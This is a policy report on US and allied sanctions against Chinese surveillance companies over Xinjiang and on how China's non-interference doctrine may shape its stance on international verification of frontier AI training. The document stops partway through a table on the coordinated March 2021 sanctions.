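# Sanctions on Chinese surveillance technology and Beijing's view of outside scrutiny as interference

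## Background: Xinjiang, surveillance companies and the principle of non-interference

Since 2019 the United States and several of its allies have imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, police bodies and officials over the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. Many of the companies make surveillance equipment, and some are among China's best-known artificial intelligence firms. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and says the sanctions interfere in its internal affairs. It uses similar language about sovereignty in its proposals for governing AI. Researchers elsewhere are working out how international rules on the most powerful AI systems might operate. Much of the checking that such rules would need would bring foreign inspectors, or their instruments, into Chinese data centres.

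### The campaign in Xinjiang

Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has about 26 million people. Roughly 45 per cent are Uyghurs, most of them Sunni Muslims, and 42 per cent are Han Chinese. Riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, in July 2009, and a series of violent incidents in cities elsewhere in China killed scores of people. The government blamed terrorists, and in May 2014 it launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to religious extremism and separatism. One of the most careful outside accounts of what followed is a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022), based on Chinese laws, official statistics, satellite images, leaked police files and interviews with 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in the region.

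From April 2017 the authorities sent large numbers of people to what they called Vocational Education and Training Centres. The government described these as schools that trainees could quit at any time. None of the former detainees who spoke to OHCHR had been able to leave, none had seen a lawyer, and most had stayed between two and 18 months. Regional law did not provide for the centres until October 2018. One leaked list gives the reasons for sending 311 people there, including wearing a veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. The criminal courts also grew harsher, sentencing 86,655 defendants in Xinjiang to five years or longer in 2017, up from 8,136 the year before.

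Nobody outside the government knows how many people passed through the centres. A UN committee cited estimates in 2018 ranging from tens of thousands to over a million. OHCHR would not confirm any total, though it concluded that the centres had held a "substantial proportion" of the Muslim minority population between 2017 and 2019. Zenz (2022), working from hacked police files, puts the figure at more than 12 per cent of Uyghur adults in 2017–18. OHCHR, citing the same files, ties a figure of that size to one county, Konasheher, so it is a weak basis for estimating the total across the region. The government says that every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019 and that the centres have closed, but OHCHR could not verify this.

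Outside the centres, the campaign changed daily life. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives (2018), Adrian Zenz dated neighbourhood "grid" policing and big-data surveillance to 2014–2015, and a much larger expansion of manpower to the arrival of a new regional Party secretary, Chen Quanguo. Chen's police built "convenience police stations", small posts with six to thirty staff, at close intervals through the towns. Zenz and James Leibold, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in 2017, estimated from job advertisements and other public notices that there were 7,500. China's minister of public security gave a similar figure, 7,629, in a leaked 2018 speech. One person interviewed by OHCHR said that road checkpoints turned a journey of two and a half hours into one of nine.

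Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the authorities were forcing residents to provide biometric data. OHCHR describes iris scans, facial images, facial recognition cameras, and police access to phones and financial records. Officers could combine this information in databases, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flagged people for investigation and possible detention.

### What the companies sold

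The police bought much of this technology from private suppliers. The term "surveillance firm" covers any company that sells cameras, face or voice recognition, phone extraction tools or data platforms that police use. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cut off 28 Chinese organisations, including eight such firms, from American goods through its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, a note published at the time by the Washington think tank CSIS, gathers press reports on what each firm supplied. Most of this evidence is second-hand and often qualified with "reportedly" or "allegedly", but it gives a fair idea of how the work was divided among them.

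The law firm Morrison Foerster counted Hikvision and Dahua among the world's largest makers of video surveillance products in *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019). Most of their cameras monitor shops, offices and car parks. According to New York Times reporting cited by CSIS, the two companies also created a face recognition system designed to pick out ethnic minorities, which they began to phase out in 2018.

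SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu sell software that makes camera images searchable. A face recognition program turns a face into a string of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored faces. SenseTime reportedly supplied such software for police camera networks and for smart glasses that let an officer photograph someone in a crowd, check the picture against a state database, and receive a name and address. Megvii's Face++ does the simpler job of confirming that a person at a counter or checkpoint matches the identity card. CSIS gives less information about Yitu, beyond reports that it worked with the government on mass surveillance software.

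iFlytek does for voices what those firms do for faces. It reportedly supplied "voiceprint" technology to police in Xinjiang, and developed a pilot system that could find a particular person's voice in phone conversations. Meiya Pico works on the phone itself. Press reports linked it to MFSocket, an app that police used in random street checks to copy a phone's photographs, audio, location data, call logs, contacts and messages. Police used MFSocket in other parts of China as well, and the same is true of most of these products. Xinjiang was an unusually intense market for technology that Chinese police were buying everywhere.

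SenseTime and iFlytek have since also moved into large general-purpose AI models, which is one link between the dispute over surveillance and the debate about advanced AI.

### Non-interference, from Tibet to the internet

Non-interference is the principle that states must not intervene in matters that are for another state to decide. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter is the text most often quoted for it. Under that clause, nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures by the Security Council.

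The Charter's domestic-jurisdiction clause is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it restrains the UN and does not regulate what one government may do to another. Hans Kelsen's *Limitations on the Functions of the United Nations* treated it as a restriction on the organisation's powers. States' duty not to intervene in one another's affairs rests on customary law and on the sovereign equality proclaimed in Article 2(1). The word "essentially" is also open to interpretation. The Covenant of the League of Nations referred to matters "solely" within domestic jurisdiction, but by 1945 few matters of any importance were still solely domestic. The Charter also lists the promotion of human rights among the UN's purposes. The text therefore leaves room for argument over whether a government's treatment of its own citizens is a domestic matter. China's own commitments leave more room, because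 it is a party to the conventions against torture and racial discrimination, on which OHCHR relied in its assessment.

China's preferred statement of the principle is its own. In April 1954 it signed a treaty with India on trade and pilgrimage across the Tibetan border. Most of the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the People's Republic of China* (1954) concerns market towns, mountain passes and the paperwork of porters and mule drivers. Its preamble, however, sets out what became known as the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence:

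- respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty
- non-aggression
- non-interference in each other's internal affairs
- equality and mutual benefit
- peaceful coexistence

The treaty makes non-interference a duty that states owe directly to each other, which Article 2(7) does not do. It also dealt with a frontier region whose people were mostly not Han Chinese, so the principle has been associated with China's minority regions since it first appeared in a Chinese treaty.

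China later wrote the Five Principles into its constitution. Marking their seventieth anniversary, President Xi Jinping called non-interference a "golden rule" and presented the principles as protection for small and weak countries against power politics (Xi (2024), in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*). Many former colonies see non-interference the same way, and its appeal is sincere enough in places where foreign troops or creditors have run the country's affairs. The principle also helps governments avoid discussing their prisons.

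In the 2010s Chinese leaders applied the principle of non-interference to the internet. Chinese academics had been arguing about sovereignty and "digital colonialism" since the mid-1990s, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, a critical history from 2024. The government's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), which China Daily carried, turned the argument into policy. It said the internet within Chinese territory was under Chinese sovereignty and asked other countries to respect that. The same section extended this authority to what people could read and write online, banning content including material that subverts state power, harms ethnic unity or spreads rumours.

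Xi set out the doctrine as "cyber sovereignty" at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), he argued that the UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality extends to cyberspace, so each country has the right to choose its own model of internet regulation without interference. Rights groups replied that China was only trying to justify its own control of the internet, as DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported. That was surely one motive, but Xi also complained in the speech about foreign hacking and cyber surveillance, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying, and there is no reason to think that complaint was insincere. Cyber sovereignty can serve both to keep foreign spies out and to keep China's own citizens quiet.

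### Frontier training, oversight and verification

Frontier training is the computation that produces the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A developer runs thousands of specialised chips for months on vast amounts of text, images and code, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Answering a user's question afterwards is a separate, far smaller computation called inference. Matching a face against a police database takes even less computation and does not require a frontier model.

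Oversight means outside rules on frontier training and ways to check compliance, from simple reporting to inspection. No such treaty is in force, but there are drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit large-scale training and let a technical body limit how fast chips exchange data, so that they could still run existing models but not train big new ones. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock monitoring equipment.

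Verification is the part of oversight that checks whether declarations are true and whether the parties are keeping their commitments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into confirming that a country's declared uses of AI chips are accurate and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Power meters in a data centre are one possible tool. If the chips draw much more electricity than the declared work requires, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Baker and colleagues look for ways to keep models, data and code confidential during such checks, though they say that many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing. They also warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information.

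Sovereignty makes outside scrutiny difficult for every country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns may hinder these methods before technical limits do, and leaves open how the United States and China would check on each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom of action. Any Chinese reluctance therefore does not by itself need an explanation specific to China.

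### The question

Beijing's experience of sanctions over surveillance may lead it to see oversight of frontier AI training as a way into its domestic affairs. Foreign researchers and journalists used satellite images, public notices and leaked files to piece together what was happening in Xinjiang, and foreign governments then punished the companies and officials implicated. A government that has been through this could reasonably expect an AI inspector's report to lead to similar punishment.

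The question combines a claim about cause with a claim about motive, and the two need different evidence. A shift in Chinese positions after 2019, or statements by Chinese officials drawing the connection themselves, would support the causal claim that the sanctions changed how Beijing regards oversight. The history counts against any strong version of that claim, because Beijing had been invoking non-interference for 65 years before the first listings of surveillance firms and had applied it to the internet by 2015. The sanctions did not create Beijing's position, though they may have hardened it or given it a new target.

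According to the exposure explanation, Beijing resists oversight because it would reveal, and invite judgement of, how the state uses and controls AI inside China. Other explanations are that Beijing is protecting military or commercial secrets, suspects inspectors of spying, or won't accept limits while the United States is ahead. Any of these motives could produce the same speeches about sovereignty, so the speeches alone can't show which motive is the real one. Records of internal deliberation would help a great deal. Without them, it would help to know which checks Beijing accepts and which it refuses, because a government worried mainly about exposure should object much less to a power meter than to an examination of its training data or of how its police use a model.

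Beijing may fear exposure, and the sanctions may have turned it against oversight, but either could be true without the other. Beijing might have feared exposure even if no one had sanctioned a camera company. Or the sanctions might have turned it against oversight for a reason other than fear of exposure. It may have concluded from them that Washington will use any leverage it has over Chinese technology.

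## The US Entity List and the surveillance companies on it

Washington's leverage over Chinese surveillance firms comes mostly from their need for American chips and software. The Entity List penalises foreign organisations by restricting their access to such products. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Commerce Department created the list in 1997 to hinder nuclear proliferation. Since 2019 it has added police bureaus, camera makers and, most recently, developers of large AI models.

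### Getting on the list, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, which chairs it, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member department can propose a name. The committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait, and a majority is enough to add an organisation. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher interagency bodies in turn, and then to the President.

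The legal test for listing an organisation is loose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the committee to have reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use the same phrase for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. The committee does not have to publish the facts. For the 28 organisations listed in October 2019, the bureau gave one sentence of specifics, accusing them all of a role in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang. It also did not have to invite comments beforehand, because export control rules are exempt from that usual requirement.

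A listed organisation can ask to be removed, a right that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) wrote into the regulations in the same rule that widened the grounds for listing. The firm writes to the committee's chair with its reasons and supporting information. The members then vote on the same timetable as for an addition, but removal has to be unanimous, whereas three votes can add a company. The bureau may remove an organisation that has stopped the offending conduct and is unlikely to resume it. The export regulations allow no appeal against a refusal, though a firm can still sue. The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

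The committee can list a firm that refuses an end-use check, stalls or gives false answers. In these checks, US officials or people acting for them visit a site to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as the buyer said. The committee can also list a firm because the host government persistently fails to cooperate, even if the firm could do nothing about it. Chinese officials therefore already deal with a system in which Americans ask to enter Chinese premises and a refusal can bring trade penalties. The checks cover American goods, not police conduct, but they are a closer precedent for AI verification than anything else in the dispute over Xinjiang.

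### What a listing covers

For the organisations listed in October 2019, the licence requirement applies to every item subject to US export rules, including ordinary parts that most Chinese buyers can order freely. The bureau ruled out all the usual exceptions. It also set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. They judge a few kinds of goods case by case, mainly protective gear against chemical or biological agents and equipment for detecting explosives. The bureau did not allow this case-by-case review for the five more Xinjiang companies it listed in March 2023.

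US export rules apply to American-made goods anywhere in the world, and to foreign-made goods in which controlled American content exceeds a set share, normally 25 per cent for China. For some listed organisations, marked by footnotes on the list, the rules also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology. Huawei is the best-known of these organisations. The rules usually do not cover a Chinese camera with a Chinese chip and Chinese software.

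A listing does not freeze a company's assets. The Treasury has a separate list for that, and Americans must block the property of anyone on it and stop dealing with them. The Entity List does not stop Hikvision from keeping a bank account in New York, selling cameras to American shops or taking money from American investors, though other US measures restrict its sales and its investors. The Entity List does not forbid joint research either, but a listing can make partners nervous. Within days of the October 2019 announcement, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a project with SenseTime, according to a Bloomberg report carried by WorldECR (2019).

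### One chip, three routes

Suppose that a listed camera maker in Hangzhou wants 10,000 image-processing chips made in the United States.

Suppose a company on the Entity List first tries to buy American chips directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to apply for a licence, even for an ordinary chip, and BIS will probably refuse. If the manufacturer ships without a licence, it breaks US law, and it can be liable even if it did not know that the customer was on the list.

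The camera maker then asks a distributor in Shenzhen to place the order. The licence requirement still applies, because it covers any transaction in which the listed firm is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the final user, including transfers within China. The distributor would therefore need an American licence to send the chips from Shenzhen to Hangzhou. In practice, the manufacturer may see only an order from a distributor with thousands of customers. If BIS finds out, it can list the distributor, or it can inform the manufacturer that sales to the distributor now need a licence because the distributor may be acting as a front.

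In October 2025, the United States added Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor, to the Entity List over parts found in drones used by Iranian-backed groups. Arrow had approval to resume normal business ten days later, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), and the units' American ownership evidently helped.

The third route is through a subsidiary, and the law on this has changed twice. Until September 2025, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard, which it described in the Federal Register (2025). Under that standard, the restrictions on the camera maker covered its branch offices but not a separately incorporated subsidiary, unless BIS had listed the subsidiary by name. An unlisted subsidiary could therefore buy the chips for its own use. It could not lawfully pass them to its parent, but an exporter in California had little chance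 of knowing whether it did.

SenseTime told investors in its 2021 share prospectus that the 2019 listing applied to its Beijing company and not to legally separate companies in the group. BIS tried to cover such companies by listing subsidiaries individually. The five Xinjiang companies it added in March 2023 have names such as Luopu Haishi Dingxin Electronic Technology, and the official notice does not mention a parent. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post article *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that all five were subsidiaries of Hikvision.

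The "Affiliates rule" of September 2025 closed this route by automatically extending the owners' restrictions to any company in which listed organisations owned 50 per cent or more. The rule counted their combined stakes, so it covered a joint venture in which one listed firm held 30 per cent and another held 25 per cent. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and, if ownership was unclear, resolve the doubt before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exception that applied. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect, so for now the camera maker's unlisted subsidiary can buy the chips again.

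### Human rights as a ground for listing

The Entity List at first mostly targeted organisations that might help to spread weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls*. The grounds for listing later widened to anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy, but the usual concern was still that goods might end up with a missile programme or a sanctioned government. In October 2019, BIS instead objected to how the Chinese police treated people in China. It did not need to allege that anyone had smuggled American technology or threatened the United States.

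It is disputed how new the human rights grounds for the 2019 listings were. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) presents human rights as a longstanding ground, citing rules from November 2012 and April 2014 that mention "export control violations involving abuse of human rights". That wording ties the abuse to a breach of export law. The 2019 listings dropped this tie and covered an entire regional police force and some of China's most valuable technology companies. BIS therefore has a fair claim to the legal authority, though the earlier rules offer limited precedent for how it was used in 2019.

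In July 2020 BIS listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, over forced labour. The company sued, arguing that the law did not allow listings for human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2022, finding that such listings fell "comfortably within" the Commerce Secretary's powers and stressing the deference that judges owe the government in foreign affairs. In March 2023 BIS added the protection of human rights "throughout the world" to the listing criteria.

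To defend that change, BIS cited the congressional history of the 1979 export law on which its older rules had relied. Supporters of that law in Congress wanted controls to serve human rights aims, among them "changing the human rights policy of another country". That aim closely fits what Beijing calls interference, and American legislators had it in mind forty years before any Chinese camera company was listed.

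### The waves since 2019

BIS has added Chinese organisations to the Entity List in batches, and those over Xinjiang have combined surveillance with other complaints. The table shows the main batches and the two from 2025 that matter most for AI.

| Date | Chinese organisations added | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 28: the Xinjiang public security bureau, 19 subordinate bodies and eight companies | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang |
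| May 2020 | Nine: a forensic institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a textile company and seven technology companies, including CloudWalk | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang |
| July 2020 | 11, including two units of the genomics company BGI | Forced labour and genetic analysis of minorities |
| July 2021 | 14, mostly electronics and surveillance suppliers | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang |
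| March 2023 | Five Hikvision subsidiaries | Repression and surveillance in Xinjiang |
| December 2024 | The camera maker Uniview and a police technology supplier | Surveillance and other human rights abuses |
| January 2025 | The AI developer Zhipu and its subsidiaries | Military modernisation |
| March 2025 | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Inspur units, among others | Military modernisation |

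The May 2020 batch extended the list from cameras to the equipment behind them, adding the face recognition companies CloudWalk and Intellifusion and the telecommunications equipment maker FiberHome. In July 2021 BIS added smaller contractors further down the supply chain that were little known outside the Chinese security trade. Some later listings had more than one ground. BIS added the camera maker Tiandy in December 2022 over accusations about both Xinjiang and sales to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In March 2023 it listed 37 entities, including six organisations in China and Burma for human rights violations and companies that it linked to ballistic missiles (Thompson Hine, *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List*, 2023).

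BIS removed one of the organisations listed over Xinjiang, the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute, in November 2023, just after President Biden met Xi in California. American officials explained the removal as a way to restart cooperation against fentanyl, the synthetic opioid. They did not argue that the institute had changed its conduct in Xinjiang, although petitioners for removal are supposed to show such a change.

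### From cameras to AI developers

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and builds general-purpose language models. BIS listed it in January 2025, accusing it of advancing China's military modernisation through its AI research. Two months later BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, on similar grounds. The academy was one of the few Chinese institutions with working ties to safety researchers abroad, and had hosted foreign scientists in March 2024 for a dialogue on the dangers of advanced AI. BIS also listed subsidiaries of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers, whose parent company had been on the list since 2023.

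None of these listings mentioned Xinjiang. American officials see them as part of a separate policy, in which the 2019 listings punish abuses and the 2025 listings are meant to slow a military rival. The distinction matters less to the listed companies, because Zhipu and Hikvision face broadly the same licence requirement, under the same section of the regulations, after a vote by the same committee. The list has columns for the licence requirement and the review policy but not for the reason, which is given in the notice of each listing.

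SenseTime and iFlytek also develop large language models, and that work falls under a restriction that Washington imposed because of their face and voice recognition.

Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of overstretching national security and using the Entity List to contain Chinese companies. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a commentary published the same day on the nationalist site Guancha, traced an expanding American idea of "security" from Huawei's telecoms equipment to TikTok's data and DJI's drones. Neither Lin nor the commentary mentioned Xinjiang or the camera companies. Their statements fit a government that thinks Washington will use any excuse to hold back Chinese technology better than one preoccupied with what foreigners might learn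 about its police. But there are only two of them, both prompted by a story about AI and chips, so they can't settle whether Beijing sees human rights sanctions and AI controls as one campaign.

### The list as a bargaining chip

The Affiliates rule took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November, after trade talks. BIS had good administrative reasons for the rule, since listed firms could set up new companies faster than the committee could list them, and the Treasury already used a similar ownership test for its own sanctions. In Beijing's view, however, the rule extended American restrictions overnight to an unknown number of companies that no official had examined individually.

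The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on the day the American extension took effect that it would hold off on penalties against certain American firms for two more months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in their latest trade talks. If the American suspension lapses in January, subsidiaries of Hikvision, SenseTime and Zhipu will automatically come under the licence requirement.

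New listings had also become part of the bargain, though less openly. In June 2026 Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that in 2025 the committee had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list. Commerce had not published the decisions. At least 75 of the companies were Chinese firms in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The sources said Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese firms since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not answer directly when Reuters asked why it had published no additions since October.

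The committee's rules make such a delay easy because they set a deadline for the vote that clears a name for publication, but none for publishing it. A company can therefore remain free to buy American technology for a year after the committee has decided to list it. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the pause was the longest in more than a decade and was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

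A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations and of trying to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The reported case against the company also does not involve Xinjiang. By early December 2026, the United States had not announced a listing.

BIS has also tightened controls that depend on a company's nationality rather than its name. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The Entity List did not close off this remote access, because using a chip over the internet is not the same as importing it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek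 was renting access to Nvidia chips it could not buy. For frontier training, country-wide chip rules now matter more than whether a developer is on the list. The Entity List adds restrictions on ordinary parts and software that those rules do not cover, and it stigmatises the companies it names.

### What the listings cost

The listings did not cripple the large surveillance companies. Hikvision's annual reports show revenue rising 60 per cent, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, and iFlytek more than doubled its revenue over the same period. Hikvision's profit slipped from 12.4 billion yuan to 12.0 billion, but the Entity List does not account for all of that decline. Chinese local governments, which buy many cameras, ran short of money after the property market collapsed, and several Western countries restricted Hikvision's products for their own reasons.

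Hikvision had prepared for its listing in October 2019. Reports that Washington was considering it appeared in May, and the company nearly doubled its inventories that year, from 5.7 billion yuan to 11.3 billion. The stock gave it time to redesign products around other suppliers' parts. Camera chips are fairly easy to replace because they are cheap and do not need the most advanced factories, but the chips used to train AI are much harder to replace. iFlytek turned to Huawei's Ascend processors to train its language models and promotes this as a selling point, though Chinese AI chips have generally been less capable than Nvidia's best.

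Share offerings suffered more visibly. Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019, six weeks before BIS blacklisted it. It let that application lapse, tried Shanghai instead, and withdrew there in 2024. Yitu also gave up on a Shanghai listing. Both companies were losing money, which would have put off some investors anyway, and CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in 2022 despite being on the Entity List. SenseTime raised about 740 million dollars in Hong Kong in December 2021, after a separate US investment ban delayed the sale. Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after BIS added it to the Entity List. By then, investors seemed to treat the Entity List as a known drawback of backing Chinese AI.

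Export controls also hurt American suppliers. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva found that US companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. These suppliers lost about 130 billion dollars in combined market value, and the economists found no evidence that they had replaced the lost business by moving supply chains to the US or friendly countries. The study covers export controls of every kind, prominently those on chips, so it cannot separate out the losses from the Xinjiang listings. Its findings do suggest that a listing also deters suppliers from sales that the rules allow.

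### Whether the police changed

The best evidence that listings changed behaviour comes from Hikvision. In late 2024 the company disclosed that it had withdrawn from five surveillance projects that it had taken on around 2017 for local authorities in Xinjiang. The projects were in the same part of its business as the five subsidiaries that BIS had listed in 2023. American pressure is the most obvious explanation, since companies do not readily give up long government contracts.

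Hikvision's withdrawal is much weaker evidence about the police. By 2024 the cameras had been in place for years, and a supplier's departure does not remove them. Chinese police can also buy from dozens of domestic firms, most of which BIS has never listed. Listing the Xinjiang police bureaus themselves stopped American exports to them, but this mattered only where they still wanted American products. DNA equipment was one such product, but publicity had already led the American manufacturer Thermo Fisher to announce in February 2019, eight months before the first listings, that it would stop selling it in Xinjiang.

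The changes in Xinjiang from late 2019 give supporters of the sanctions only weak evidence that the listings worked. In December 2019 the government announced that all trainees had left the centres, and journalists who visited in 2021 found fewer checkpoints and less visible policing. But the announcement came two months after the first listings, too soon for a shortage of American parts to have had any effect, and more than a year after UN experts and foreign governments had begun asking about the centres. The authorities may also have decided they no longer needed so many checkpoints, having detained so many people and installed so many cameras.

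There is stronger evidence that the listings made Xinjiang contracts a commercial liability for a few large companies that wanted to sell abroad than that they influenced Chinese policy. A small contractor in Urumqi with no foreign customers or American parts had little reason to notice them. Nobody can rule out some influence on policy without internal Chinese records.

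## Other sanctions over Xinjiang and their reach into AI research

The Entity List controls what exporters may send to a Chinese camera maker or police bureau. It doesn't cover officials' bank accounts, pension funds' shares or imported cotton shirts, so the United States has dealt with those through other measures, and some of its allies have adopted similar ones. Few of these measures have much to do with AI, but one, a list meant for investors, nearly shut several Chinese AI companies out of the field's leading academic conference in 2026.

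### Officials

In July 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned Chen Quanguo, then Party secretary of Xinjiang, along with three other current or former officials and the regional public security bureau. Chen sat on the Politburo and was the most senior Chinese official the US had sanctioned up to that point. The Treasury used the Global Magnitsky Act of 2016, which lets the President sanction foreigners for serious human rights abuses in any country. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put all five on its list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), which froze any American assets they had and banned dealings with them in services as well as goods.

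Few police chiefs in Urumqi keep savings in American banks, so an asset freeze does more harm through banks elsewhere, which need access to dollars and tend to drop anyone on the sanctions list. Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, came under similar American sanctions that August over the city's security law. She later said she was keeping piles of cash at home because she had no bank account.

At the end of July the Treasury added the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories and towns, to its sanctions list. Under the Treasury's ownership test, the sanctions also covered the corps's many subsidiaries.

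In October 2019, the same week as the first Entity List additions over Xinjiang, the State Department announced a visa ban on officials it held responsible for detaining or abusing Muslims there, and said the ban could extend to their families. It did not publish the officials' names. In July 2020 it publicly barred Chen and two colleagues, along with their immediate relatives, from entering the United States.

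The sanctions do not seem to have damaged careers. In March 2021, four Western jurisdictions sanctioned Wang Junzheng, who ran the corps as its Party secretary. Seven months later, Beijing promoted him to Party secretary of Tibet.

### Investors

In June 2021 President Biden widened an existing ban on American investment in Chinese military companies to cover makers of surveillance technology used for repression. Americans may not buy or sell the listed companies' publicly traded shares and bonds. The ban does not stop them from doing business with the companies, working for them or using their software.

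Hikvision was on the first list. The Treasury added SenseTime on 10 December 2021, just as the company was about to price its Hong Kong share offering. According to the Treasury, a SenseTime subsidiary had developed face recognition software that could pick out Uyghurs, and had claimed in patent applications that it could do so even when they wore beards, sunglasses or masks. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed the offering and relaunched it a week later without American buyers, with Chinese state-backed funds among the main investors. On 16 December, the Treasury added eight more companies, including Megvii, Yitu, CloudWalk and the drone maker DJI.

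### Goods made in Xinjiang

American law has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officers had to gather evidence against a particular producer or product before they could block imports. They issued a dozen orders over Xinjiang between 2019 and 2021, covering hair products, clothing, computer parts and eventually all of the region's cotton and tomatoes.

Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has required customs officers to presume that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a special list. An importer must either obtain an exception by producing "clear and convincing" evidence to the contrary, or show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company.

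Evidence from inside Xinjiang is very hard to get. Several large inspection firms stopped auditing factories there in 2020 because workers could not speak freely to them. This lack of access protected Chinese exporters before the act, since nobody could prove much against them, but it now counts against them.

AI verification could work the same way. The parties to an agreement might presume that a large data centre was breaking the rules unless its owner let inspectors in. Chinese officials have already seen the United States use such a presumption, so they have a reason to resist one for AI even if their data centres contain nothing embarrassing.

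### Cameras in Western buildings

Governments have mostly justified restrictions on Hikvision and Dahua equipment on national security grounds, though the restrictions often appear in lists of Xinjiang sanctions. Congress barred US federal agencies from buying the two companies' cameras in August 2018, more than a year before the first Entity List additions over Xinjiang. A second stage of the ban, from August 2020, stopped agencies from signing contracts with businesses that used the equipment.

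The Federal Communications Commission has to approve most electronic devices before they go on sale in the United States. In November 2022 it stopped authorising new Hikvision and Dahua models until the companies could show that they would not sell them for purposes such as guarding government buildings. Models it had already approved stayed on the market, though in October 2025 the commission gave itself the power to restrict those too.

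In November 2022 Britain told its ministries to stop equipping sensitive sites with cameras made by companies subject to Chinese intelligence law. Canada went further in June 2025, when its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business after a national security review and banned government departments from buying its products. Hikvision asked a federal court to review the order.

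These governments feared what Beijing might see, and concluded that equipment from a rival power did not belong in a sensitive building, whatever the manufacturer promised. Beijing could use the same argument against foreign monitoring devices in its data centres, even if it had nothing to hide about its police.

### Four sets of sanctions in one day

On 22 March 2021 the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States announced sanctions over Xinjiang within hours of one another, each under its own law.

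| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Targets named that day |
|---|---|---|
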